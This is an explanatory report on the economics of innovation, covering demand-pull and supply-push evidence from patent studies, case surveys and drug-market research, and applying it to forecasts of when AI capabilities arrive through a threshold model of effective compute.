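# Demand-pull and supply-push in forecasting when AI capabilities arrive

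## What do demand-pull and supply-push mean for a forecast?

Demand-pull and supply-push are rival explanations of why people make particular inventions at particular times. On the demand-pull view, expected buyers and profits determine which inventions appear and when. On the supply-push view, also called technology push, an invention appears once scientists and engineers have the knowledge and tools to make it. Economists have argued over the two since at least the 1960s, when Jacob Schmookler used patent counts to argue for demand-pull and drew many critics. Since the 1980s, most scholars of innovation have treated the two forces as complements, and they now disagree about how much each matters in a given field and period.

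That disagreement now matters for AI forecasts. AI companies buy enormous amounts of computing power with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers later. If that money determines the pace of progress, a forecaster estimating when AI will first do some task should watch revenue and investment closely, and a collapse in AI spending would delay the date by years. If progress depends on ideas that nobody can produce on demand, the same collapse might hardly change the date.

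### Invention, first use and diffusion

Early accounts of push and pull both described innovation as a sequence of stages, known as the linear model of innovation. The technology-push version, common from the 1950s to the mid-1960s, ran from basic science through engineering and manufacturing to marketing and sales. The market-pull version that followed started with a need among buyers and ran through development and manufacturing to sales. Critics objected that both versions leave out feedback, such as when manufacturing problems send engineers back to the design or customers find uses that suggest new research. The stages are now used mainly to label different dates in a technology's development.

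Invention is the first demonstration that something can be done. First commercial use, which economists often call innovation, is the first sale of a product built on the invention. Diffusion is the spread of the technology among users. *AI as Normal Technology* applies these stages to AI. It uses large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In its account, early adoption begins when individuals use AI to create simple apps.

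The gaps between the stages can be long, and inventors often misjudge how their inventions will be used. The economist Rosenberg collected examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Einstein worked out the physics underlying the laser in 1916, some 45 years before engineers developed the technology. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to file for a patent on it because light had never mattered to telephony, yet by 1988 a transatlantic cable that combined lasers with optical fibre could carry 40,000 conversations, against 138 for the best cable of 1966. Marconi expected steamship companies and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, and did not think of broadcasting. Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers would satisfy the whole world. Rosenberg considers that error understandable, since the electronic computer of the time filled a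 large room and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes. Forecasters misjudged the demand for computers because they did not foresee how much the machines would improve. Rosenberg chose his cases for their importance and calls them anecdotal, so they don't show how often foresight fails. They do count against the simplest form of demand-pull, because the markets that eventually made these inventions valuable were not the ones their makers had in mind.

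An AI capability forecast concerns the earliest of the three dates, capability arrival. This is the date when an AI system first performs a defined kind of task to a defined standard, even if the system is still in a laboratory and has no customers. If a model correctly closes a company's monthly accounts in a developer's internal test in March, the capability arrived in March, though most firms may take years to use AI for their accounts. The standard should be defined as carefully as the task, since a system that succeeds half the time may appear long before one that succeeds 99 times in 100.

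### Demand, opportunity and appropriability

In economics, demand is how much of something people are willing to buy at each price, which differs from how much they need it. People with a rare disease need a cure whether or not anyone can pay for one, but there is demand for it only to the extent that they, their insurers or their governments would pay.

Much of the older literature blurred demand-pull and supply-push. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed studies that had credited market demand with causing innovations, and concluded that most of them defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included other influences. Almost any successful invention meets some need, so a theory that counts every need as demand will fit almost every case. In *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, Chidamber and Kon (1993)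 traced much of the push-pull dispute to researchers using different definitions and asking different questions.

The strict definition has its own difficulty, because a new product has no market yet and so no measurable demand curve. For this reason, Teubal and Twiss (1979) argued in *On User Needs and Need Determination* that innovations respond to needs vaguer than market demand. A forecaster can keep the economist's definition by including expected demand, meaning what inventors and their backers believe buyers will pay. Even when these beliefs are wrong, they can lead to a great deal of research funding.

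Demand is only one of the standard explanations for how much firms spend on research and development (R&D). *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure* (Levin and Reiss, 1984) gives two others, technological opportunity and appropriability.

Technological opportunity is how much improvement a given research effort can yield in a field at a given time. Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, defines it by the cost and difficulty of innovating in different areas, which may reflect the nature of the technology or the state of scientific knowledge. It is a measurable form of the supply side of the dispute. *On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities* attributes it to advances in science, technology from other industries and institutions, and feedback from an industry's own earlier advances. This feedback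 makes push and pull harder to separate, because buyers of current products may also be funding the knowledge used to develop later ones.

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its maker can keep. Jaffe expresses the rest as the fraction of a firm's research that "leaks out" to others. At zero the firm keeps everything, and at one its research is a public good. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) assume that a firm needs to capture enough of the return to make its research worthwhile. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, they asked 650 R&D managers in 130 lines of business how firms do this. Rivals can get around many patents, which are the textbook method. Earlier studies of aircraft and semiconductors had found that firms in those industries relied mainly on a head start over competitors and on the savings that come with production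 experience. Stronger protection also doesn't always speed invention. Where each advance builds on the last, a firm that controls a key step can block the next one, and Levin and colleagues doubt that the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s could have advanced as fast as it did under strict protection.

Appropriability determines how much of what buyers would pay reaches the people who fund research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI can accelerate its own development, cites experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. AI revenue therefore understates AI's value to its users, but funding for more research depends on revenue and hopes of future revenue.

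### The inputs to AI progress

AI developers use computing power, or compute, in several ways. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experimental compute powers research runs that do not produce a released model, such as trials of a new design. Inference compute runs a trained model for customers or the developer's own researchers. How a developer divides its compute among these uses affects what its spending buys. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

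Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it on one basic measure of performance had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole development process. This range is wide enough to change any forecast based on these estimates.

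Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, effective compute has risen twelvefold.

Three more measures recur in this field. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled to a full year, usually the last month's multiplied by twelve, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another, with everything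 else held fixed. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by about 41 percent, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41.

### A threshold model

A simple model shows why the source of progress matters to a date. Suppose that a capability arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold M times today's level, and that effective compute multiplies by g every year. The wait in years is

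t = ln(M) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Published timeline models add many moving parts to this core. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true threshold for any important capability. The 3.3-fold rate is the pace at which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. The twelvefold rate combines fourfold growth in training compute, the low end of the historical range they cite, with threefold algorithmic progress.

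| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for a 1,000-fold threshold | Time gained by a one-off doubling | Extra wait if the threshold is 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10.0 years | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3.3x | 5.8 years | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 12x | 2.8 years | 3 months | 11 months |

A lasting change in growth moves the arrival date far more than a single burst of spending does. Slowing from 3.3-fold to twofold growth a year adds more than four years to the wait for a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, and the effect of such a change is larger for more distant capabilities. A one-off doubling of effective compute, with growth of 3.3-fold a year before and after it, brings arrival forward by only about seven months, however distant the threshold, because effective compute takes that long to double at that rate.

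Money may also buy less effective compute than a forecaster assumes. If effective compute responds to spending with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget raises it by only 41 percent and gains three and a half months instead of seven.

If the capability also requires an idea that money does not buy, it arrives only once both the idea and sufficient compute are available. Suppose compute would be sufficient in 5.8 years and the idea will come in year 8. Doubling effective compute today would make compute sufficient in 5.2 years, but the capability would still arrive in year 8. A slump could still delay it. If growth in effective compute fell to twofold a year, compute would not be sufficient until year 10, and the capability would arrive two years later than it otherwise would. A forecaster who thinks such an idea is missing therefore has good reason to discount a boom in spending, but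 less reason to discount a slump.

Real cases fall between these extremes, because money hires researchers and buys the experiments in which they find ideas. Those ideas may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs. In their extreme version, capability equals the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute, multiplied by training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality alone to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, but raising training compute to 1,000 as well brings it to a million. A spending freeze would then eventually stop progress, even if researchers kept finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less drastic reading of the evidence. Researchers may have favoured algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute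 to keep growing, and under a lasting shortage they might find ones that suit small runs. Past rates of algorithmic progress don't show which reading is right, because compute was growing throughout the period.

### Three ways for demand to enter a forecast

Demand can increase the inputs to AI development. Customers pay for AI, or investors fund it because they expect customers to pay, and developers spend the money on chips, researchers and data. Better systems then attract more money, which closes the economic feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop, for example if revenue barely responds to better models. In the threshold model, this kind of demand changes g, the rate of growth.

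Revenue can also indicate capability already reached. Businesses that keep paying for an AI system have presumably found it useful, and a jump in annualized revenue may reveal an ability that standard tests missed. Such evidence changes the estimate of how far away the threshold is, but not of how fast capabilities are approaching it. The evidence usually comes late, since customers pay after the capability exists, and it is noisy, since revenue also depends on prices and the share of value that the seller captures. Rising revenue may justify both a higher estimate of present capability and a forecast of faster investment, but a forecaster whose growth rate comes from a past trend risks double counting, because that trend already includes the investment that past revenue financed.

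Demand can also influence which capabilities developers pursue. If software companies pay more for AI than hospitals do, a developer has reason to collect programming data before medical data. This lowers the threshold for programming relative to medicine, so programming ability may arrive earlier with no change in total effective compute. Demand can also come from the developer itself, which wants an AI system that can do AI research, whatever the market would pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate while output does not. An AI system that can do AI research might therefore be close while forecasters see little sign of it in sales figures.

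## Did demand or technical opportunity drive past invention?

Schmookler, an economist, counted patents to find out whether inventors respond to markets or work through whatever existing knowledge makes possible. He thought the second view didn't explain why people often have the necessary knowledge for years before anyone builds on it, or why they make some of the inventions it allows and not others. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, looked for both explanations mainly in the costs and profits that inventors expected.

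### Schmookler's patent counts

Schmookler assigned US patents to the industries that would make or use the inventions, then compared the counts with each industry's investment. His best data came from railroads, where he had 90,000 patents on everything from locomotives to snow removal. For about a century, railroad patents, investment and share prices rose and fell together in long swings of 13 to 23 years. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment did. The Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, so Schmookler concluded that inventing and investing had moved at about the same time.

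Such a pattern could also arise if inventions caused the investment, so Schmookler tested this. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, but it peaked around 1910. To check whether only important inventions had this effect, he and an assistant listed about 250 of them and resolved doubtful dates in favour of the theory that invention leads. Even then, important inventions led investment at six turning points, lagged at six and tied at two. Changes in railroad output and employment, by contrast, generally turned one to seven years before investment. Schmookler inferred that demand for transport drove investment, and that either investment or the forces behind it drove invention.

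His explanation was that a better brake costs the same to develop whether railroads buy a hundred new cars or ten thousand, but it earns far more in the second case. An inventor with several half-finished ideas will therefore work hardest on the one whose market is growing. Companies that set research budgets as a fixed percentage of sales produce the same pattern.

In *Invention and Economic Growth*, Schmookler (1966) also made comparisons across industries. For up to 23 industries and several periods between 1936 and 1950, he compared each industry's investment with the number of patents on capital goods (production machinery and equipment) meant for its use. Investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many such patents. The correlation was highest when he compared patent applications with investment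 two years earlier.

Schmookler then sorted a different sample of patents by the industry that had made the invention. Sales in those industries accounted for only about 43 percent of the variation in patenting. He attributed the difference to technological opportunity. Chemical and electronics firms could draw on richer knowledge and made more inventions per dollar of sales, but they aimed these inventions at whichever industries were buying. On this account, demand determined what inventions were for, while technological opportunity largely determined which industries made them.

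He conceded that the pioneer inventions that establish an industry have to come before investment in it, and that his claims about railroads covered only what followed those inventions. In petroleum refining, important inventions began to multiply before 1840, about two decades before investment took off in 1859. He also thought major inventions might have driven investment in papermaking. His evidence for demand-pull therefore mostly concerns improvements within an established industry.

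Schmookler also asked how often science had prompted an invention. His assistants compiled a list of about 1,000 important inventions in railroads, farming, papermaking and petroleum refining. Most of the records did not include what had prompted the invention. The others almost always cited an industrial problem, and a scientific discovery was the direct stimulus in only one or two cases. Many of the refining and papermaking inventions nevertheless depended on chemistry. Schmookler compared science to a reference book that inventors consult when they need it. Even so, inventors may have had to wait for the science they needed.

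### What the case surveys found

In the 1960s and 1970s, other researchers tried to settle the question by studying individual innovations. Myers and Marquis (1969) studied 567 innovations at 121 American firms, largely through interviews. Chidamber and Kon report that the primary factor was recognition of a technical opportunity in 21 percent of them, market factors in 45 percent and manufacturing needs in 30 percent. Myers and Marquis combined the market and manufacturing groups and classified three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. A 1974 review by Utterback found a similar share, 60 to 80 percent.

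Project SAPPHO, a British study, compared successful innovations with failures that had competed for the same market. Its second phase covered 43 such pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments. The successful firms had understood their users' needs better, and later writers often cited the project as support for demand-pull. But Chidamber and Kon point out that two of the four leading determinants of success were strong R&D and contacts with outside scientists. Pairing products by market may also have excluded the most novel technologies, which had no defined market.

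Two American government studies reached opposite conclusions about how much science contributed to invention. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 research "events". It classed 91 percent of these as technology and 9 percent as science, including only 0.3 percent as science done without a practical goal. Soon afterwards, the National Science Foundation sponsored TRACES, which traced five innovations, including the oral contraceptive and the video tape recorder, back to about 340 events. TRACES attributed about 70 percent of these events to research with no practical mission.

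The sponsors had opposite interests in the answer, but the studies also covered different periods. Hindsight concentrated on work since 1945, whereas TRACES went back much further and found that undirected research had been most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. A short history of a product tends to begin when someone has a use in mind, while a longer one may begin with research done for another reason. Chidamber and Kon cite an example from Casey (1976), who used records from 1932 to 1972 to trace high-fructose corn syrup to medical research on cell metabolism.

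Langrish and colleagues, who studied winners of a British award for innovation, gave one another the same sets of facts and still disagreed about where the innovations had originated.

### The 1979 critique

Mowery and Rosenberg examined eight of the studies most often cited for demand-pull. They objected that these studies confused wants with market demand, and they proposed a stricter test. Demand would count as the cause only if the demand curve facing the firm had demonstrably shifted, meaning that buyers would now buy more at a given price.

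Suppose a new alloy lets a manufacturer build a cheaper engine, and the manager tells an interviewer that the firm made the change because customers wanted lower prices. A survey might record the innovation as demand-led, even though customers had always wanted lower prices and only the alloy was new. Myers and Marquis's figure of 30 percent for manufacturing needs is open to this objection, since a firm's wish to cut its own costs is not a shift in what buyers will pay.

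The surveys also measured different things. One might identify the event that started a project and another the factors that separated commercial success from failure, so similar percentages did not mean that the surveys had confirmed the same result. Mowery and Rosenberg further objected that some of the work drew conclusions about invention from evidence about the spread of innovations. Buyers plainly influence which products sell, but forecasting when a capability will arrive depends on whether they influence when someone first makes the product work.

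Most of the surveys had selected innovations that succeeded, so they could not show how many equally strong demands produced nothing. SAPPHO paired successes with failures, but the failures were projects that firms had thought feasible enough to attempt. It therefore left out demands that nobody knew how to begin meeting.

Such wants are the hardest evidence for a pure demand theory to explain. People wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries before anyone could supply them, and a want that hardly changes can't explain when the cure came. Rosenberg made a similar point against Schmookler in 1974, arguing that the state of science makes some inventions far more costly than others at a given time. A defender of demand-pull can answer that rising incomes turned old wants into effective demand, which helps in some cases but doesn't explain why equally rich buyers got one cure decades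 before another.

Mowery and Rosenberg considered demand necessary but not sufficient, and they worried that governments would cut basic research if they believed the surveys. Their criticism of vague needs applied less to Schmookler than to the survey researchers because he had measured demand in dollars of investment, so his correlation needed a different test.

### Re-testing the correlation

Scherer (1982) repeated Schmookler's analysis with much broader data in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*. Schmookler's sample had included too many older industries, such as lumber and paper, and accounted for only 6 to 8 percent of the relevant US patents. Scherer collected 15,112 patents that 443 large corporations received between June 1976 and March 1977, about 61 percent of all patents issued to US industrial corporations in that period. Four students, including an organic chemist and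 two engineers, examined every patent and recorded which industry had made the invention and which would use it. Their classification covered 245 manufacturing industries.

Investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods inventions across the industries that used them, well below Schmookler's figures but still a substantial association. The relation was also no longer proportional. In the version of the analysis closest to Schmookler's, an industry with twice the investment had about 61 percent more inventions directed at it (an elasticity of 0.69). Measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 percent of the variation in industrial-materials inventions, so Schmookler had happened to choose the class of inventions that best fit his theory.

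Scherer next looked at the industries that made the inventions, where sales alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation in patents. Before running the analysis, he had sorted these industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their knowledge to be. Allowing the relation between sales and patents to differ between groups raised the figure to 81 percent. An extra million dollars of sales went with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in the baseline group of mainly mechanical industries.

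Some of that gap could reflect patenting habits. Car companies, for example, spent about six times as much on R&D per patent as the average firm in the sample. But Scherer got very similar results when he used R&D spending instead of patents. The 81 percent and the 54 percent don't directly conflict, because one concerns where inventions come from and the other where they are used. Together they support a weaker version of Schmookler's own view that technical opportunity shapes where inventions come from and demand shapes where they are used.

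Neither figure shows what caused what. Dawid, Pellegrino and Vivarelli (2017), in *The Role of Demand in Fostering Product vs Process Innovation*, explain how the order of events in the data can mislead. If a supplier invents a better machine and immediately sells more of it, but the patent appears two years later, the data will show sales rising before invention. Scherer's results also leave the timing in doubt. Patents matched investment best with no lag between investment and the probable date of invention, which he thought might be chance or might mean that inventors had anticipated the demand.

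Kleinknecht and Verspagen (1990) reduced this problem by studying R&D spending, which comes before the invention it pays for. Dawid and colleagues report that the study found a significant relation between growth in demand and growth in R&D across 46 Dutch sectors. Comparing growth rates also removes the correlation that arises simply because large industries tend to have more of everything, including investment and patents. Geroski and Walters (1995) studied British economic data over time and found that output affected later innovations and patents, with no evidence of an effect in the other direction.

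Demand and inventive activity are positively related, though less strongly than Schmookler reported, and the relation is clearest for production equipment. The Dutch evidence on R&D is probably the more secure part of this finding, but it concerns research effort rather than inventions. A sector with hard problems can double its research budget and get few additional inventions, so the relation cannot by itself explain when a particular invention appears.

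### Technological paradigms

In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed a way to combine the two sides. He argued that engineers in a field work within a technological paradigm, a shared model of the technology and of the problems worth solving. For example, once engineers had the basic design of the microprocessor, the obvious problems were to increase its computing capacity and reduce its size. Dosi called the resulting path of improvement a technological trajectory. He took the term paradigm from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had described how scientists in a field share assumptions about its problems until a new framework replaces them.

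In this account, scientific and technical opportunity determines which paths exist, and demand helps select among them and set how much effort goes into each. Buyers might reward a faster chip over a smaller one, but they could not have obtained either by paying makers of mechanical calculators the same money. Physical limits also constrain the path. *An Overview of Innovation*, a 1986 chapter by Kline and Rosenberg, gives the example of metallurgy, which limits how hot many machines can run. That limit rises only slowly, even with continuous scientific effort.

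Dosi's distinction helps explain why Schmookler's railroad findings and Rosenberg's objections can both be right. Most railroad patents improved a system that engineers already understood, so a larger market could attract more improvements fairly quickly. When nobody knows what causes a disease, researchers have no such understanding to build on. The distinction is harder to apply in forecasting because a paradigm is easier to identify after it has succeeded. Engineers working toward a distant goal may not know whether they need to keep improving their current approach or find a different one.

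Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona, in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* (2012), used statistical methods to map the most influential articles on push and pull, and confirmed both technology and demand as sources of innovation. They also emphasised firms' competences, the internal abilities that let a company match a technology to a market. A lack of these abilities is another reason why demand and knowledge may coexist for some time without producing anything. But their map summarises what scholars have argued and does not estimate how strong either force is.

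### Evidence from US industry networks

A more recent study, *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023), found support for only one side. It covered 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, in five-year steps, and linked them in two networks. The market network was built from input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and the innovation network from citations between patents. For example, buying chips links computer makers to semiconductor makers in the market network, and citing semiconductor patents links them in the innovation network.

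Hötte then tested whether changes in one part of these networks predicted output or patenting five years later. Her models controlled for lasting differences between industries, shocks shared by all industries, each industry's own past growth, and factors such as wages and investment. She looked for effects between the two networks and, within each network, for effects in both directions.

| Influence tested | Hötte's finding |
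|---|---|
| Patenting on later market growth | Positive, mostly from patents in the industries whose work an industry cites |
| Market growth on later patenting | No clear effect |
| Suppliers' output on customers' output | Positive but small, and uneven across industries |
| Customers' output on suppliers' output | No support |
| Patenting in cited industries on patenting in the industries that cite them | Positive |
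| Patenting in citing industries on patenting in the industries they cite | Small and negative |

Hötte's largest estimate was for knowledge from other industries. A 1 percent rise in her measure of patenting in the cited industries was associated with a market about 2.6 percent larger five years later. She cautions that the measure varies very little, so small deviations can appear to have large effects. An industry's own patent count had no direct effect on its market growth once she accounted for the industry's position in the network. However, 1 percent more patents in an industry was associated with about 1.05 percent more patents there five years later.

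These results seem to contradict Schmookler and Scherer, but the studies made different comparisons. Schmookler and Scherer compared industries with large markets to those with small ones. Hötte removed those lasting differences and looked at changes within each industry. She also looked for effects after about five years, whereas the earlier studies found the closest match within two years or with no delay. If inventors respond to the demand they expect, some of their response will come before the market has grown, and that part would not appear as demand-pull in Hötte's models.

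Hötte's measure of invention also matters. A patent citation shows that one patent builds on another's knowledge, not that a customer asked a supplier for something better. Taalbi (2020) used records of commercialised products and the industries that used them, and found that both customers' demand and suppliers' technology drove innovation. Hötte suggests that the findings may differ because the studies counted different things.

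The period may also have favoured supply-push. The effects Hötte found were much stronger after 2000 and in the metal, machinery and electronics industries, which include the fast-growing makers of computers and semiconductors. She thinks technology-push may dominate while a technology is emerging, and demand may matter more once firms turn to incremental improvements. Walsh (1984) described the same sequence in chemicals, where breakthroughs created markets whose growth then induced smaller inventions. If the sequence is general, the balance between push and pull depends on how mature a field is, so an average over many industries will be a poor guide to any one of them.

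### From patent counts to dates

If both forces matter, as the consensus holds, then neither strong demand nor an available scientific idea alone guarantees that an invention is near. Buyers have wanted some things for centuries without getting them, and inventors may put their time into something that pays better. In an established field, a collapse in investment will probably slow improvements within a few years, as it did on the railroads.

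To predict when a capability will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much demand and technical opportunity each matter, not just that both do. Doubling demand might bring an invention forward by a month or by a decade. Scherer's elasticity seems to offer a way to estimate the effect. Suppose a capability needs 100 further inventions and a field produces 10 a year. If doubling investment raised that rate by 61 percent, the wait would fall from 10 years to a little over six.

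That calculation assumes that investment causes the inventions, that the field responds immediately and that any 100 inventions would be enough. Scherer's comparison between industries in the 1970s cannot support the first two assumptions, and the third fails if one of the required inventions is a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make. Patent counts are a poor guide to such discoveries because they can rise for years without anyone making the one that is needed.

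The share of variation that a factor explains cannot replace this information. Scherer's 81 percent describes differences in patenting between industries such as electronics and steel. It does not mean that opportunity accounts for 81 percent of the wait for an invention, or that demand could change only the remaining 19 percent. Two industries might differ mainly in opportunity while progress in each still depended heavily on its budget.

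To estimate how demand affects invention, researchers need cases where a market grew for reasons unrelated to new inventions. For example, an ageing population enlarges the market for some drugs whether or not chemists have found better ones.

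## How much does a larger market speed up invention?

Good inventions create their own markets, so comparing sales with inventions can't show how much a larger market speeds up invention. Economists have tried to get around this by studying market changes that neither inventors nor their discoveries caused, such as those from ageing populations, vaccination rules, energy crises and a war.

Most of these studies find that larger markets speed up invention, but their estimates of how much vary widely. One estimate is that a market 1 percent larger leads to about 4 percent more new drugs, and another is 0.23 percent. The evidence more consistently shows that a larger market quickly draws companies into late-stage development, where they test and finish products that are nearly ready. It has much less visible effect on the early research that makes new kinds of product possible.

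### Directed technical change

In 1932, the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, would encourage labour-saving machines. Daron Acemoglu later developed the theory of directed technical change, in which inventors choose what to improve based on expected profit. Inventions that help to produce scarce, expensive goods are attractive because each unit sells for more (the price effect), while inventions for abundant inputs are attractive because more producers can use them (the market-size effect). When producers can easily replace one input with another, the market-size effect is stronger, and inventors concentrate on whichever input has become more plentiful.

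*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) tested the theory on the British cotton industry during the American Civil War. The war reduced supplies from the Southern states, and British mills switched to lower-quality cotton from India. Inventors then developed technologies that made better use of Indian cotton, whereas the price effect alone would have led them to try to make the scarce American cotton go further. The price of Indian cotton relative to American returned to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful, because the new technologies had made it more valuable to the mills. British manufacturers already knew how to spin cotton, so this case resembles Schmookler's railroads more than the search for a cure.

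Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, apply the market-size effect to drugs, using a model that also includes technological opportunity. Suppose each dollar of research produces δ new drugs on average, and the company with the best drug in a category earns a profit of π a year until a better drug replaces it. If better drugs arrive at a rate of n a year and the interest rate is r, owning the best drug is worth π / (r + n). Companies keep entering until a dollar of research is worth only a dollar, so δπ / (r + n) = 1, which gives

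n = δπ − r

Profit in this model is a fixed share of sales, so doubling the market doubles the rate of new drugs when the interest rate is small. Doubling δ has the same effect, because demand and opportunity are multiplied together. If nobody has any idea how to treat a disease, δ is close to zero and even a huge market produces no research. The model doesn't determine whether differences in δ or in market size explain more of what companies invent, so Acemoglu and Linn turned to data.

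### Two estimates for new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boom as their outside shock. It shrank the market for drugs young people use and enlarged the market for drugs middle-aged people use. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to measure how spending on each category varied with age. They then held this pattern fixed and calculated each category's potential market from 1970 to 2000 using only changes in the total income of each age group, so extra spending on a successful drug could not inflate the measure.

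They found that a 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. The figure was similar for the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the US market, which are closer to real inventions. Controlling for federal research funding made little difference. But when antibiotics were excluded, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell by more than half, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

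Drug companies seem to have responded to demand they expected to arrive 10 to 20 years later. Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients matched the size of the market five years later somewhat better than its size at the time, and approval typically comes 10 to 15 years after the research. But ageing is unusually easy to predict, and companies may not respond as early to demand they are less sure of.

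Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used drug revenue from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. They used population, national income and the number of deaths from each group of diseases to isolate the revenue that new drugs had not caused. Their average elasticity was 0.23, so doubling a market would bring only about 17 percent more new drugs. When they assumed the same elasticity for every class of drug, the estimate fell to about 0.10. At 0.23, one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue. That is plausible, because developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion and production and marketing took roughly half of revenue.

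Dubois and colleagues also collected earlier estimates, which the table compares with their own.

| A 1 percent increase in | Goes with an increase of |
|---|---|
| Potential US market for a drug category | 4 percent in new non-generic drugs |
| Market for drugs after a US insurance expansion | 2.8 percent in early-stage clinical trials |
| Number of people with cancer | 0.58 percent in chemotherapy regimens |
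| Drug prices | 0.58 percent in R&D spending |
| Expected US launch price | 0.5 percent in drugs under development |
| Global revenue for a class of drugs | 0.23 percent in new chemical entities |

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. In a growing market, for instance, companies may start many more trials without many more drugs succeeding.

Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from the definition of the market. Acemoglu and Linn's potential market leaves out any change in how much people of a given age use each kind of drug. In their data, actual use grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in the potential market. Measured against the actual market, their elasticity would therefore be about one, as their model predicts. This conversion is rough, since new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

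That still leaves a gap between one and 0.23. If companies keep entering until profits disappear, an elasticity below one means that each additional drug needs more revenue than the last. Dubois and colleagues suggest this is because competing drugs push down profit margins, research teams duplicate each other's work, companies have already found the easiest drugs, and approval has become more expensive. Their data are also more recent and include countries where governments hold down prices. Acemoglu and Linn, however, found no sign that the effect of market size had weakened after 1985, so the difference in dates may not explain much.

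Both studies compared drug categories within the same period, so their results show how companies divide their research rather than how much they do in total. Acemoglu and Linn also ran their analysis without removing changes shared by all categories, and the elasticity fell to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new active ingredients. They caution that other things also changed over those years. Still, a weaker effect on total research would make sense, because a company can move chemists from one disease to another faster than universities can train more chemists.

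The two estimates imply very different dates. In the earlier example, a field needs 100 further inventions and makes 10 a year. If invention responded immediately, doubling the market would cut the wait from 10 years to 5 at an elasticity of one, but only to about 8.5 at an elasticity of 0.23.

### Clinical trials and earlier research

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, had separate data on vaccine patents, animal tests, clinical trials, and approvals, so she could see which stage of research responded to the market, which a count of new drugs can't show. She studied three US policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986, the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and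 in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. The policies were meant to increase use of existing vaccines, and none followed a recent breakthrough.

Vaccine research was growing anyway, so Finkelstein compared the six diseases with up to 26 others that the policies did not affect.

| Stage | Estimated change per affected disease per year | Timing |
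|---|---|---|
| Company patent applications | 0.2 more, not statistically significant | No clear effect even after ten years |
| New animal tests | 0.1 more, not statistically significant | No clear effect even after ten years |
| New clinical trials | 1.2 to 1.3 more | Began after about one year |
| New approvals | 0.3 to 0.4 more | Began after seven years or more |

Before the policies, each of these diseases averaged only half a clinical trial a year. For every extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected, companies spent about 6 cents more a year developing the vaccine.

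A company can't discover a vaccine, test it in animals and start a clinical trial within a year. Finkelstein concluded that companies already had feasible vaccines "on the shelf", set aside because they did not expect them to be profitable. People in the industry told her that this was routine. Nearly all of the extra trials in the first three years came from companies that already sold vaccines, which were the most likely to have such projects. In an earlier version of the work, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, she described the response as the commercialisation of existing technology.

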